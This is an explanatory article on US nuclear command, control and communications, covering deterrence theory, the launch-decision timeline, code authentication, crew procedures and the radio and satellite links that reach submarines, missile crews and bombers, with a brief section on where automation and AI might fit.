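# Nuclear command, control and communications, and the place of AI in the chain

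## What nuclear communications do and why deterrence depends on them

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the system of people, procedures, sensors, command posts and links through which a country's leaders direct its nuclear forces. Nuclear communications are the part of that system that carries warning of an attack to the leaders, the conference in which they decide what to do, and their orders to the crews who hold the weapons. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and outsiders know most about the American system. Even so, Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) caution in *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, a report on a workshop of fifty specialists, that secrecy limits what any outsider can claim.

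These systems have to work under conditions that few other networks face. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, the American system must work at all times, including during and after an attack on the country. This requirement comes from the theory of deterrence.

### Deterrence and the second strike

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by making sure that the attacker would suffer an unacceptable loss in return. It depends on the force that would be left, and usable, after the enemy had struck. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, wrote that "To deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." Strategists call that ability a second strike. Wohlstetter was responding to a view common among writers in the 1950s, that deterrence followed more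 or less automatically from owning the weapons. The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had argued that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs, an attack would still be folly. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would arrive. Even if the bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything except being inside the bomb's crater, the chance of one surviving the attack aimed at it would be about one in a million.

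Wohlstetter set out six hurdles, all of which a second-strike force must clear. It has to run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, make and communicate the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. Communicating the decision looked especially difficult for the forces best at surviving. A submarine at sea or a bomber in the air is hard to find and hit, but it is also far from whoever gives the orders and relies on a radio link that an enemy may jam or cut by destroying the transmitting centre.

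The United States now divides its long-range nuclear weapons among a "triad" of ballistic missiles in underground silos, ballistic missiles on submarines, and bombers. Silos cannot move, so their crews may have very little time to receive an order. A submarine can wait, but it has to receive the order underwater. Bombers can take off on a warning and come back if it proves false, which missiles cannot reliably do. In the procedure that Wohlstetter described, bombers took off with instructions to return to base unless they received a second order to continue. An enemy able to block that order could send the whole bomber force home without shooting down a plane, which is why a force that cannot receive orders does not deter an attack.

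A little arithmetic shows how large the effect can be. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's public handbook on nuclear weapons, gives planners this formula for the probability that a weapon arrives at its target (PA):

PA = WSR × PLS × PTP

WSR is the reliability of the weapon system, PLS is the chance that it survives an enemy strike before launch, and PTP is the chance that it penetrates the defences. If each is set at 0.9 for illustration, PA is about 0.73, so about 73 out of 100 missiles arrive. The formula has no separate factor for whether the launch order arrives. If all 100 missiles depend on a single communications link with an even chance of surviving, the average drops to about 36, but in any one case either about 73 missiles arrive or none do. This is because a cut link stops every weapon that depends on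 it, while mechanical faults and air defences mostly stop weapons one at a time.

For that reason, an attacker might leave many of the weapons alone and try to kill a country's leaders or cut them off from their forces. Strategists call such an attack decapitation. Wohlstetter had worried about value concentrated at a single point, and estimated that one missile costing perhaps $16 million could destroy an unprotected bomber squadron worth half a billion dollars. A command centre on which hundreds of weapons depend would be an even more valuable target. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces how fear of decapitation in the late 1970s contributed to Presidential Directive 59 of 1980, which made enduring command links and the survival of leaders explicit aims of American policy.

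One objection is that an attacker can never be sure every link will fail, and even a small chance of nuclear retaliation may be enough to deter. Wohlstetter thought this argument confused the defender's uncertainty with the attacker's. The defender may be unsure how well the system would hold up, but the attacker can keep watching for weak points and choose when to strike. His reply is strong when a system has a few obvious weak points, but considerably weaker when it has many different links, because the attacker would have to count on all of them failing together. Neither side has direct evidence, because nobody has ever tried a nuclear attack on a nuclear power's command system.

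Durable communications also affect what leaders do before any attack has landed. A president who expects to be able to reach the forces an hour from now can wait out a doubtful warning, without the pressure to use them before contact is lost.

### Five functions and four parts

In American usage, "nuclear command and control" is the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, and only the president can authorise the use of a nuclear weapon. "Communications" covers the means of getting that authority to where it is needed. The Department of Defense lists five functions for the whole system. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026), a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, explains each one. The government's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, words them differently,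 as Hays sets out.

| Function | What it involves | Wording of the 2022 review |
|---|---|---|
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on friendly and hostile forces, from sensors, commanders and intelligence | Detection, warning, and attack characterization |
| Planning | Preparing and revising plans for nuclear and other forces | Adaptive nuclear planning |
| Decision-making | Reviewing and consulting when leaders consider using or moving weapons | Presidential decision-making conferencing |
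| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to use, stop or disable weapons, and preventing unauthorised use | Receipt and execution of presidential orders |
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces | Management and direction of nuclear forces |

The 2022 wording follows the course of a crisis more closely, while the older list gives more space to the routine work of keeping forces ready. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2024) reduces the job to four steps: detect and characterise an attack, bring the president and senior advisers into a conference, send the decision to the forces as an authenticated emergency action message (a short coded order that the crew can verify came from someone entitled to give it), and keep control of the surviving forces. The last step is easy to forget, but a president who cannot reach the forces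 after starting a nuclear exchange has no way to end it.

Cortino and Murphy reproduce a Pentagon diagram that divides the hardware into four parts. Sensors, chiefly infrared satellites and radars, detect and track missiles. People assess the warning and issue orders from command posts, some in buildings and some in aircraft. Links ranging from ordinary telephone lines and undersea cables to radio and satellites connect everything. The fourth part is the forces themselves, with the receivers in their silos, submarines and cockpits. Strategic Command, the military headquarters in Nebraska responsible for American nuclear forces, runs one of the main command posts.

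### The always/never requirement

The system must ensure that crews can always carry out an authorised order, whatever has happened to the network, and that a weapon never goes off by accident or without such an order. Specialists call this the always/never requirement, a phrase that the political scientist Scott Sagan credits to his colleague Peter Feaver. Engineers and officers also speak of positive control (always) and negative control (never).

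Most measures that help meet one demand make the other harder to meet. A president worried about decapitation could let officers further down the chain launch on their own. Retaliation would then no longer depend on one person surviving, but more people could start a war by mistake or on their own initiative. A president worried about rogue or mistaken launches could add approvals and coded locks, but each of these would have to work during a nuclear attack. The United States has tightened control in this way after frights. Hays recounts that some of President Kennedy's advisers felt at times during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis that they were losing control of the nuclear forces. Hays adds that such worries prompted or sped up the fitting of permissive action links, which stop anyone from arming a weapon without authorisation.

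The same conflict affects the design of each message. A stricter check on orders makes a crew less likely to accept a false one, but more likely to reject a genuine one that arrives garbled through a disturbed atmosphere. Deciding what crews should do when they hear nothing is even harder. Having them do nothing is safe in peacetime, when silence nearly always means a broken radio, but in war that rule gives an enemy a reason to attack communications.

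Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces a passage from *The Limits of Safety* (1993) in which Sagan concludes that politicians had asked the military "to do the impossible". He thought the commands had done the job less well during the Cold War than the public knew, but better than anyone had a right to expect. Good communications cannot remove the conflict between ensuring that nuclear weapons can always be used when ordered and ensuring that they are never used otherwise, but they are one of the few things that help with both. When a president is more certain of reaching the crews, there is less reason to let them act alone.

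### A fourth leg, or a patchwork

Retaliation depends so heavily on communications that one might count them as part of the deterrent. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defense, argued in 1985 that command and communications systems matter as much in deterring a nuclear strike as the weapons or the strategy for using them. Hayes and colleagues take up Carter's point and call NC3 "a virtual fourth leg" of the triad, and Cortino and Murphy report that many officials and experts now describe it this way. The Department of Defense cites official policy that the deterrent is "only as effective as the command and control network" that makes it work.

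The argument is sound, but the image is slightly off. The three legs of the triad back one another up, so if an enemy found a way to track submarines, the bombers and silos would remain. Communications can't replace any of the legs, and all three need them. "Backbone", the word in the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, is a more accurate description. The difference matters in practice because a country can still have a second strike after losing one leg of its triad, but not after losing every means of giving an order.

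Cortino and Murphy note that people often describe NC3 as a "patchwork", and they count over 250 separate components. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious and attributes a figure of 250 systems to "some". Nobody designed NC3 as a whole. It began in the 1950s, when the United States and Canada built the Distant Early Warning Line, 57 radar stations across the Arctic, to detect bombers. They finished it in 1957, the same year the Soviet Union developed a missile that could reach the United States in under thirty minutes and that those radars could not detect. Radars that could detect missiles followed in 1961, and infrared satellites that could see a launch from space came into service in the 1970s. The military services bought pieces for their own purposes, and often fitted them together only later.

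The last big upgrades came in the 1980s. The Reagan administration worried that the system would not last through a large nuclear war, so it paid for more mobile command posts and better protection against electromagnetic pulse, the burst of radio energy from a nuclear explosion that can damage electronics over a wide area. After the Cold War, attention moved to counterterrorism and the equipment aged. Hayes and colleagues heard at their workshop that by 2010, capabilities serving some legs of the triad had atrophied or even failed. Responsibility for the system was scattered until 2018, when Defense Secretary Jim Mattis put the head of Strategic Command in charge of the whole enterprise. Harvey, writing soon afterwards, thought it too early to judge the change. Hays, writing in 2026, still finds too many responsibilities divided among other organisations. The Congressional Budget Office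 expects the Pentagon's work on sustaining and modernising NC3 to cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

The one real advantage of a patchwork of communications systems is that an attacker has to defeat many different kinds. But old systems bought separately may depend on the same power supply, building or satellite without anyone having planned it.

### Automation, old and new

Part of that modernisation may involve artificial intelligence, a term that covers machines that behave very differently from one another. The oldest kind of automation has been in NC3 almost from the start. In the 1950s the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, one of the first computer networks, linked the air-defence centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Today's warning process still uses automated displays of missile and space events, which officers confirm by talking to the sensor sites.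 *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes present early-warning systems as semi-automated and suggests that newer AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

Older automation follows fixed rules. A programmer specifies, for example, that a signal of a certain strength and duration always triggers an alert. The rule can be wrong, but an engineer can read it and find out why. A machine learning program instead derives its rule from examples, such as thousands of labeled sensor recordings, and may pick up patterns that no programmer would have thought of. Its accuracy depends on how closely those examples resemble the case it is judging, and there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack on the United States to learn from.

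Language models are trained on enormous quantities of text. They can summarise a stack of reports or draft a briefing in seconds, but they can also give different answers to the same question and state something false as fluently as something true. An AI agent is usually a language model with a goal and access to tools, so it can carry out a series of steps on a computer system without a person approving each one. An agent with permission to change a network's settings can therefore do harm before anyone has checked its work, whereas a bad summary does harm only if somebody believes it.

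## The steps from warning to launch order, and the time they take

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out minute by minute what would probably happen if Russia fired intercontinental missiles at the United States. Bruce Blair was a former missile launch officer who spent decades studying nuclear command, but the procedures are secret, so his timings are informed estimates.

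### Detecting and assessing the launch

Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rocket engines within about a minute. Ground stations relay the data simultaneously to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado; Strategic Command in Nebraska; and the National Military Command Center, the war room in the Pentagon. Duty officers at all three see the same readings, so if someone at one centre misreads them, colleagues elsewhere can object.

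The officers compare the sensor reports with one another and with intelligence, then estimate how likely it is that an attack is under way. According to the Department of Defense, the commander of NORAD makes this assessment for North America and the commander of Strategic Command for other regions. In Blair's timetable, both teams have four minutes from the launch to report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles threaten North America.

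The two-sensor rule also calls for confirmation from a sensor that relies on different physics, normally a ground radar. Radars detect the missiles only in mid-flight, 10 to 15 minutes after launch according to Blair and 10 to 20 according to Harvey. The president may therefore hear of an attack well before the second sensor confirms it.

### Bringing in the president

The command centres confer by telephone in a series of increasingly serious conferences. According to *Defensive Watch* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Pentagon in the 1980s opened a Missile Display Conference whenever sensors detected a launch, and the director on duty at NORAD told the others whether it threatened North America. If the answer was unclear, they moved to a Threat Assessment Conference. In the modern sequence Hays describes, a missile attack conference follows once the evidence of an attack grows stronger,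 and an execution conference is held to oversee how any order is sent.

Most launches go no further than the early stages. A declassified White House record in the National Security Archive describes one Cold War case. On 14 March the Soviet Union launched two missiles from the Kurile Islands, and the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The Pentagon convened a Threat Assessment Conference at 21:32. Five minutes later, officers had worked out that both missiles would come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east, and they ended the call. Bomber and missile forces had already changed their readiness, and the emergency command aircraft had begun to roll, before anyone knew whether there was a threat.

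Officers bring in more senior people as a threat looks more serious, and would bring in the president at once for a massive surprise attack. Accounts differ on how the president would be reached. Blair thought the head of Strategic Command might ring the president's mobile phone. For *All the King's Weapons*, a Federation of American Scientists study of launch authority, Knight-Boyle (2025) interviewed General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, who worked on nuclear policy for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They described a more formal route, in which the Pentagon war room contacts the White House Military Office, which connects the president to a secure channel.

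The president's advisers may not join the emergency conference in time. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reported that exercises and real missile launches over the previous decade had often triggered conferences that key advisers failed to join. Sometimes none of them joined, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. The conference is the president's main chance to hear a second opinion, but the president can still order a launch if a bad connection keeps the advisers off the call.

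### One person decides

The National Security Council wrote the president's sole authority over the use of nuclear weapons into policy in 1948, and the Pentagon reaffirmed it in 2024. The president may ask for advice but doesn't need anyone's agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. The secretary of defense has no veto either, though some official wording is less clear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Charter for the Centralized Direction, Management, Operation, and Technical Support* (2007), for example, describes links to the forces from "the President or Secretary of Defense". Harvey describes the secretary as one of several people who may receive the president's decision and pass it on.

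A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase known as the football. It holds the "black book" of attack options that planners and lawyers have prepared. President Carter complained that an earlier version was too dense to use in a hurry, and a former aide to President Clinton compared the shortened list to a diner's breakfast menu. The president can also ask for something that isn't on the list. According to Knight-Boyle, Strategic Command could plan a new strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but it would not have time to plan one with hundreds.

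Knight-Boyle and Hays report that the football contains communications equipment, but a caption in Blair's 2018 article describes it as holding plans and no communications gear. If the caption is right, a president away from the White House can communicate only through whatever telephone, vehicle or aircraft is at hand.

Presidents prove their identity by reading out a code from a plastic card called the biscuit. The code confirms to the command centre that the right person is speaking. The card holds no launch codes, so neither a thief nor a president who had lost contact with the command centres could use it to fire weapons directly. Cards are sometimes lost. After the attempt on President Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card in them, and the FBI later recovered it from a hospital bin.

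The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. When the president wakes the military, there may be no attack and no deadline, and the people who receive the order can ask questions. Kehler told Knight-Boyle that he would have wanted to know whether the circumstances were extreme and vital interests were at stake. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks legal doubts would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

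Blair found these assurances unconvincing. The war room normally sends the order straight to the launch crews, and senior commanders receive it at the same time, so any attempt to cancel it would almost certainly come too late. He also pointed out that military lawyers had already approved the plans for use under certain circumstances. Blair has the stronger argument about the procedure, because Kehler's safeguard depends on an officer being willing to slow the president down, and the procedure doesn't require that officer's consent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* notes that reformers now focus on preventing an unwise first strike, since earlier reforms dealt with launches that no president had ordered. Under one proposal that Blair discusses, the secretary of defense would have to confirm that an order to use nuclear weapons first was genuine, and the attorney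 general would have to find it lawful. This would also make it harder to pass off a forged order as the president's, but two more people would have to be reachable.

### Writing and sending the order

The war room staff listen to the conference and begin preparing the order while the president is still talking. After the president chooses an option and gives the right code, they turn the decision into an emergency action message. The message is reportedly about 150 characters long and contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes to unlock the weapons and codes to prove the message is genuine. Knight-Boyle estimates that this step could take one minute, and Blair estimates about two. The staff send the message over several radio and satellite links at once, so it can reach the crews even if only one link works.

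If the Pentagon is destroyed, others can receive the president's decision. Harvey lists those who might receive it: the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the head of Strategic Command, the colonel on duty in the war room, or a senior officer aboard an E-6B, a Navy aircraft that can relay orders and launch silo missiles. The E-4B, a converted Boeing 747, can replace the war room. Because a missile may be fifteen minutes away, it matters whether an E-4B is already in the air. Cortino and Murphy write that at least one always is, but the Department of Defense says only that one is always ready to take off within minutes.

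The codes are divided so that nobody along the chain has everything needed for a launch. The president has the authority and an identity code, but not the codes that unlock the weapons. The war room and its substitutes have those codes, but no authority to use them. The crews have the weapons but cannot unlock them until the launch message arrives. Each crew also keeps a sealed card, called an authenticator, in a locked safe. The code on the card must match the one in the message, so an outsider who transmitted on the right channel would still need that code.

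Blair explains that matching codes show only that the message came from a command centre holding the codes. The crews assume that the president is behind it and have no separate way to check. An order sent by mistake from a command centre could therefore pass the test, and Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. He does not give the date or the outcome.

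### What the crews do

Two officers are on duty in each underground launch centre. They follow the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part in any critical step. Crews routinely receive emergency action messages. When reporters from the Department of War (the Pentagon's secondary name since 2025) visited one launch centre, a message arrived within fifteen seconds and the crew sent the reporters back above ground.

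If the message is a launch order, the officers check it against their authenticator, enter the number of the strike plan and unlock the missiles. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missile force, compared this to cocking a gun. To fire, the two officers must turn a key and three switches at the same time. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* explains that on older equipment the keys were twelve feet apart, too far for one person to turn both.

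Even then, the crew has cast only one vote. Five crews share control of each squadron of fifty missiles, and a launch takes votes from two of them, so a single crew that has gone rogue or misread a message cannot launch the missiles alone. But three of the five crews, six officers in all, could refuse a genuine order and the missiles would still launch. The two-vote threshold therefore serves both parts of the always/never requirement, but it favors "always".

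On a submarine, the captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the key that fires the missiles, and a launch reportedly needs four people. It takes about 12 minutes, compared with two for missiles in silos, according to Brown and Lewis in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*. Submarines usually receive messages without replying, because a transmission could reveal their location, so commanders may not know whether a submarine has received its order. Hays states that submarines do not surface to receive an order. Blair wrote in 2018 that they would surface to confirm one if the alert level had not been raised beforehand, but he gives no source. Both statements could be true, since receiving an order and confirming it are separate steps.

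A president can stop weapons that have not been fired and bombers already on their way, but no one can recall or disarm a missile once it has left its silo or submarine. Bombers need eight to twelve hours to reach their weapon release points, and Harvey notes that two-way links let commanders call them back before a strike or hear from them about the damage afterwards. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) reports that General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, included knowing when to stop among the system's three purposes.

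### Thirty minutes

The table groups the steps in Blair's timetable for a Russian missile that takes about thirty minutes to arrive.

| Step | Minutes after Russian launch | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch and warning centres report their confidence | 0–4 | 4 |
| Officers reach the president and connect the advisers | 4–9 | 5 |
| The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | 9–10 | 1 |
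| The president deliberates | 10–17 | 7 |
| The president gives an order and proves identity, and the war room sends the message | 17–20 | 3 |
| Crews authenticate the message, unlock the missiles and send launch signals | 20–22 | 2 |
| Missiles leave their silos one after another | 22–27 | 5 |
| Russian warheads begin to explode | 27–30 | |

Reaching people and sending the order take eight minutes, which leaves the president seven minutes to think. Most of the other steps are hard to shorten, so any communication delay reduces those seven minutes. If connecting the president took ten minutes instead of five, only two minutes would be left to think.

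Other estimates of the decision time range from under ten minutes, which the Congressional Research Service attributes to some analysts, to two or three at best, in Lewis's *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*. The figure depends heavily on when the count starts. Blair's seven minutes start after the president's first briefing. If radar confirmation arrives at minute 15, the president has two minutes left to decide with both kinds of evidence, which is close to Lewis's figure. If it arrives at minute 20, the latest time Harvey gives, the order has already gone out.

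This deadline applies to the missiles in silos, which the incoming warheads may destroy. In Blair's timetable, the submarines don't begin firing until 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, by which time the attack has landed. Submarines are hard to find, so their only deadline is how long the command centres and transmitters can survive to send them the order.

### A launch from closer in

A missile fired from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in about 15 minutes, and Blair (2007) gave 12 minutes as the lower end for incoming missiles. The steps in the table, excluding the president's deliberation, take 15 minutes before the first American missile leaves its silo, so a 15-minute warning would leave the president no time to decide.

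The chain can move faster. Blair reported that the briefing may last only thirty seconds and that missile crews can finish their checklist in little more than a minute. The steps other than deliberation would take about seven minutes if the president answered as soon as the warning centres reported at minute 4, heard a thirty-second briefing and later took thirty seconds to give the order, and the war room sent it in one minute. That would leave about eight minutes to decide if only the first missile had to escape, or about three if the whole five-minute salvo did. This calculation uses the quickest published or plausible time for every step, so a real president would almost certainly have less. A five-minute delay in reaching the president would use up all three minutes.

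An attacker trying to paralyse the command system might aim the first missile at Washington instead of at the silos. The president would then have to send the launch order or leave the capital before the missile arrived. Harvey thinks the hardest case of the Cold War was a low-flying cruise missile fired at Washington from a quiet submarine, with little or no warning, followed at once by an attack on the missile fields. He writes that the United States never adequately solved this problem. Blair expected that such cruise missiles would probably reach their targets undetected.

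### Three moments to launch

The president can respond before the warheads land, while they are landing or after the attack is over. Writers use different names for these choices. Blair used "launch on warning" for firing before the first warheads arrive, and Lewis calls the same thing "launch under attack". Hays reserves "launch under attack" for a response after the first explosions on American or allied soil. His usage is more helpful here, because the first explosion changes the conditions in which the links must work.

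Launching on warning requires speed and accurate information above all. Sensor data has to reach the president, and the launch order has to reach the silos, in just over twenty minutes. The communication links may face jamming or intrusion, but most of them don't yet have to survive nuclear explosions. However, the president has to act on sensor data and can't recall the missiles if the data turns out to be wrong.

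Waiting for the first explosions removes most of the doubt about whether the attack is real. But communications links must keep working while warheads destroy command centres and nuclear effects disrupt radio. Staff may have to move control from a building to an aircraft in the middle of a conference, with only minutes left before the remaining silos are hit.

Riding out the attack means absorbing all of it before responding, which makes speed much less important and endurance much more so. Someone with authority has to survive, find out which forces are left, and reach them hours or days later. Blair argued that submarines could wait months for orders, and wanted the United States to plan on that basis. He proposed giving up the silo missiles and the option to launch on warning, moving the president quickly to a command post that could keep operating, and funding the protection of communications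 ahead of new weapons.

Washington does not say which of these it would choose, and Hays believes its plans contain elements of all three. In 2013 President Obama told the Pentagon to look for ways to rely less on launching silo missiles under attack, but to keep the option. Harvey thinks waiting has become more realistic since the Cold War, because each silo missile now carries a single warhead, which makes it a less tempting target, and a larger share of the warheads is at sea. In 2018, however, Blair wrote that practice had not caught up with Obama's instruction. Exercises still pressed the president to decide in six minutes or less, which insiders call "jamming". General Lee Butler, who once commanded the strategic forces, said that whatever the official policy, the military had never accepted, at the operational level, riding out an attack.

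According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of prompt launch answer that having the option does not oblige anyone to use it, and that a president would be unlikely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. That is probably true in calm times, but it is less certain in a crisis when the president has already lost contact with some of the forces and must guess whether the remaining links will survive the next half hour.

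## The links that reach submarines, missile crews and bombers

The Pentagon sends a launch order over several links at once, partly because no single link suits submarines, missile crews and bombers. A buried cable can reach a launch centre in Wyoming but can't reach a bomber in flight. A satellite can reach the bomber, but its signal fades within centimetres of entering the sea. The radio waves that reach a submerged submarine carry data so slowly that one photograph could take almost two days to arrive.

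### Matching a link to a force

Most of these differences come from frequency, the number of times a radio wave oscillates each second. Low-frequency waves follow the curve of the Earth for thousands of kilometres and penetrate a short way into seawater, but they need an enormous antenna and carry little data. The whole very low frequency (VLF) band, from 3 to 30 kilohertz, is 27 kilohertz wide, while a single FM music station takes up about 200 kilohertz. At much higher frequencies, a small antenna can send far more data, but the waves travel in nearly straight lines and need a satellite or an aircraft to relay them over the horizon.

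The table gives typical figures. One letter of text takes up about eight bits.

| Link | Reach | Bits per second | What it can withstand | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landlines | Fixed sites | Thousands on old copper, millions or more on optical fibre | Jamming from a distance, a disturbed atmosphere | Follow a moving force |
| High-frequency (HF) radio, 3–30 megahertz | Thousands of kilometres, by bouncing off the upper atmosphere | About 75 to 9,600 | Loss of satellites and relay stations | Guarantee a connection when the upper atmosphere is disturbed |
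| Ultra-high-frequency (UHF) radio | To the horizon, or much further by satellite | Thousands to tens of thousands | Loss of cables on the ground | Pass the horizon without a relay |
| AEHF satellites | Nearly worldwide | 75 to about 8 million | Heavy jamming, loss of ground relay stations | Reach an antenna under water |
| VLF from shore stations | Thousands of kilometres, and some metres into the sea | Tens to a few hundred | A disturbed atmosphere, better than HF can | Hide or move the transmitter |
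| VLF from E-6B aircraft | Similar, with less power | Tens to a few hundred | Loss of the shore stations | Stay in the air indefinitely |

Missile crews have the widest choice of links because their launch centres don't move. Cables connect the centres to the silos and to higher headquarters. These connections range from highly classified systems to simple phone lines, and Cortino and Murphy note that the wider network uses commercial infrastructure as well as the government's own. Because an enemy has years to find fixed cables and the buildings they run through, the crews also have satellite and low-frequency radio receivers. In the late Cold War the Air Force also built the Ground Wave Emergency Network, which Hays lists among the investments meant to keep orders flowing during a nuclear attack. Its relay towers used low-frequency signals that travelled along the ground, so they didn't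 depend on the upper atmosphere. The Air Force has since closed the network.

Bomber crews rely on radio and satellites. The Air Force regularly broadcasts coded messages on high-frequency (HF) radio, and anyone with a shortwave receiver can hear the letters but can't understand them without the codes. HF signals reach distant aircraft by reflecting off a layer of the upper atmosphere, so they need no equipment between the sender and the aircraft. This makes HF a useful backup to satellites, although solar storms and nuclear explosions can both disturb the reflecting layer.

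UHF gives a clearer connection over a shorter distance. The distance to the radio horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.1 times the square root of the antenna's height in metres. An aircraft at 9,000 metres can therefore reach a ground station about 390 kilometres away, and another aircraft at the same height about 780 kilometres away. A chain of aircraft could pass a message across a continent, but a bomber over the Arctic would need a satellite or HF.

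### Satellites for the worst day

The main satellites for nuclear orders belong to the Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) system, which also carries conventional military traffic. Its six satellites launched between 2010 and 2020, according to the U.S. Space Force's public fact sheet, *Advanced Extremely High Frequency System*. Aircraft, ships, submarines and ground command posts have terminals for it.

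An ordinary communications satellite sends whatever it receives back down to a ground station, which routes it onward. Milstar, the system before AEHF, moved that routing onto the satellites. According to the U.S. Space Force, Milstar satellites process messages on board and pass them directly to one another, which removes the need for vulnerable relay stations on land. AEHF satellites have the same kind of crosslinks, so a message from Nebraska can travel from satellite to satellite and reach a bomber over the Pacific without passing through a relay station on the ground.

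AEHF also offers a wide range of speeds. *Advanced EHF Payloads*, a description by Northrop Grumman, which built the communications equipment, lists a low rate of 75 to 2,400 bits per second, a medium rate of up to 1.5 million, and a top rate of about 8.2 million for each user. A planner might want the slowest setting because, at the same transmitter power, a signal at 75 bits per second puts about 109,000 times as much energy into each bit as one at the top rate, so a receiver can pick out the message through far more noise or jamming. The top rate is enough for video and large files, but planners should not rely on it during a nuclear attack.

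The Space Force describes AEHF coverage as continuous "between north and south poles", which slightly overstates it. The satellites orbit roughly above the equator at the same rate as the Earth turns, and the curve of the planet hides everything beyond about 81 degrees of latitude from them. Another Space Force fact sheet, *Advanced Extremely High Frequency (AEHF) System*, more accurately calls the coverage "near-worldwide". The Pentagon uses separate satellite payloads to cover the far north, where the shortest routes between the United States and Russia pass.

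A submarine can get a fast connection through AEHF by raising an antenna above the water, but it has to come close to the surface to do so, and an enemy might spot the antenna. Because a submarine's main protection is being hard to find, its captain would rather stay deeper and listen on VLF.

### How seawater absorbs a signal

Seawater conducts electricity because it contains salt. When a radio wave enters it, the wave drives small electric currents, which turn its energy into heat. Engineers describe how fast this happens with the skin depth, δ, the distance over which the strength of the wave's field drops to about 37 per cent of its starting value:

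δ = 1 / √(π × f × μ × σ)

Here f is the frequency in hertz, μ is the magnetic permeability of the water (practically the same as that of empty space, 4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre), and σ is its conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre for typical seawater. For a VLF signal at 20 kilohertz, the product under the root is about 0.316. Its square root is 0.562, and 1 divided by 0.562 gives a skin depth of about 1.8 metres. Power drops faster than field strength, so each metre of water absorbs about two-thirds of the remaining power, a loss of nearly 5 decibels.

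| Frequency | Skin depth | Loss per metre | Power left after 10 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 hertz | About 29 metres | 0.3 decibels | Half |
| 20 kilohertz (VLF) | About 1.8 metres | 4.9 decibels | About 1 part in 76,000 |
| 300 megahertz (UHF) | Under 2 centimetres | Over 500 decibels | Effectively none |

At 20 metres, the 20-kilohertz signal falls to about one part in six billion. No practical increase in transmitter power can make up for losses that grow this quickly, so the submarine has to bring its antenna up. It can keep its hull deeper by trailing a long wire that floats near the surface or by towing a buoy, but the crew then has to limit speed and depth to keep the antenna in position.

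The other solution is a lower frequency. Depth varies with the inverse square root of frequency, so getting ten times as deep requires a frequency a hundred times lower. The US Navy went lower still with two extremely-low-frequency transmitters in Wisconsin and Michigan, which operated at 76 hertz. Their signals could reach submarines at ordinary cruising depth. But a 76-hertz wave is almost 4,000 kilometres long, so the antennas were power lines running for tens of kilometres, and a three-letter code reportedly took about fifteen minutes to send. At that rate, a 150-character launch order would have taken more than twelve hours, so the system was mainly useful for telling a submarine to come up and receive a faster transmission. The Navy closed both transmitters in 2004, which leaves VLF as the main way to reach an American submarine that has nothing above the surface.

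### Short messages

Depth also affects how much data the crew can receive. The mathematician Claude Shannon showed that the highest error-free data rate, C, depends on the bandwidth, B, and on the ratio of signal power to noise power, S/N:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Suppose a VLF signal has 100 hertz of bandwidth and arrives as strong as the noise. The formula gives a maximum of 100 bits per second. If the antenna sinks two metres deeper, the signal loses almost 10 decibels and the maximum drops to about 14 bits per second. This example assumes the noise comes from the receiver. Noise from distant lightning, which often matters more near the surface, would weaken in the water along with the signal.

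At 50 bits per second, a plausible rate for VLF, a 150-character order takes 24 seconds to send. Sending it five times, so that a crew can fill in any part it missed, takes two minutes. That is a small delay compared with the roughly 12 minutes a submarine needs to launch. A one-megabyte photograph would take 44 hours at the same rate, but about one second on AEHF's fastest setting.

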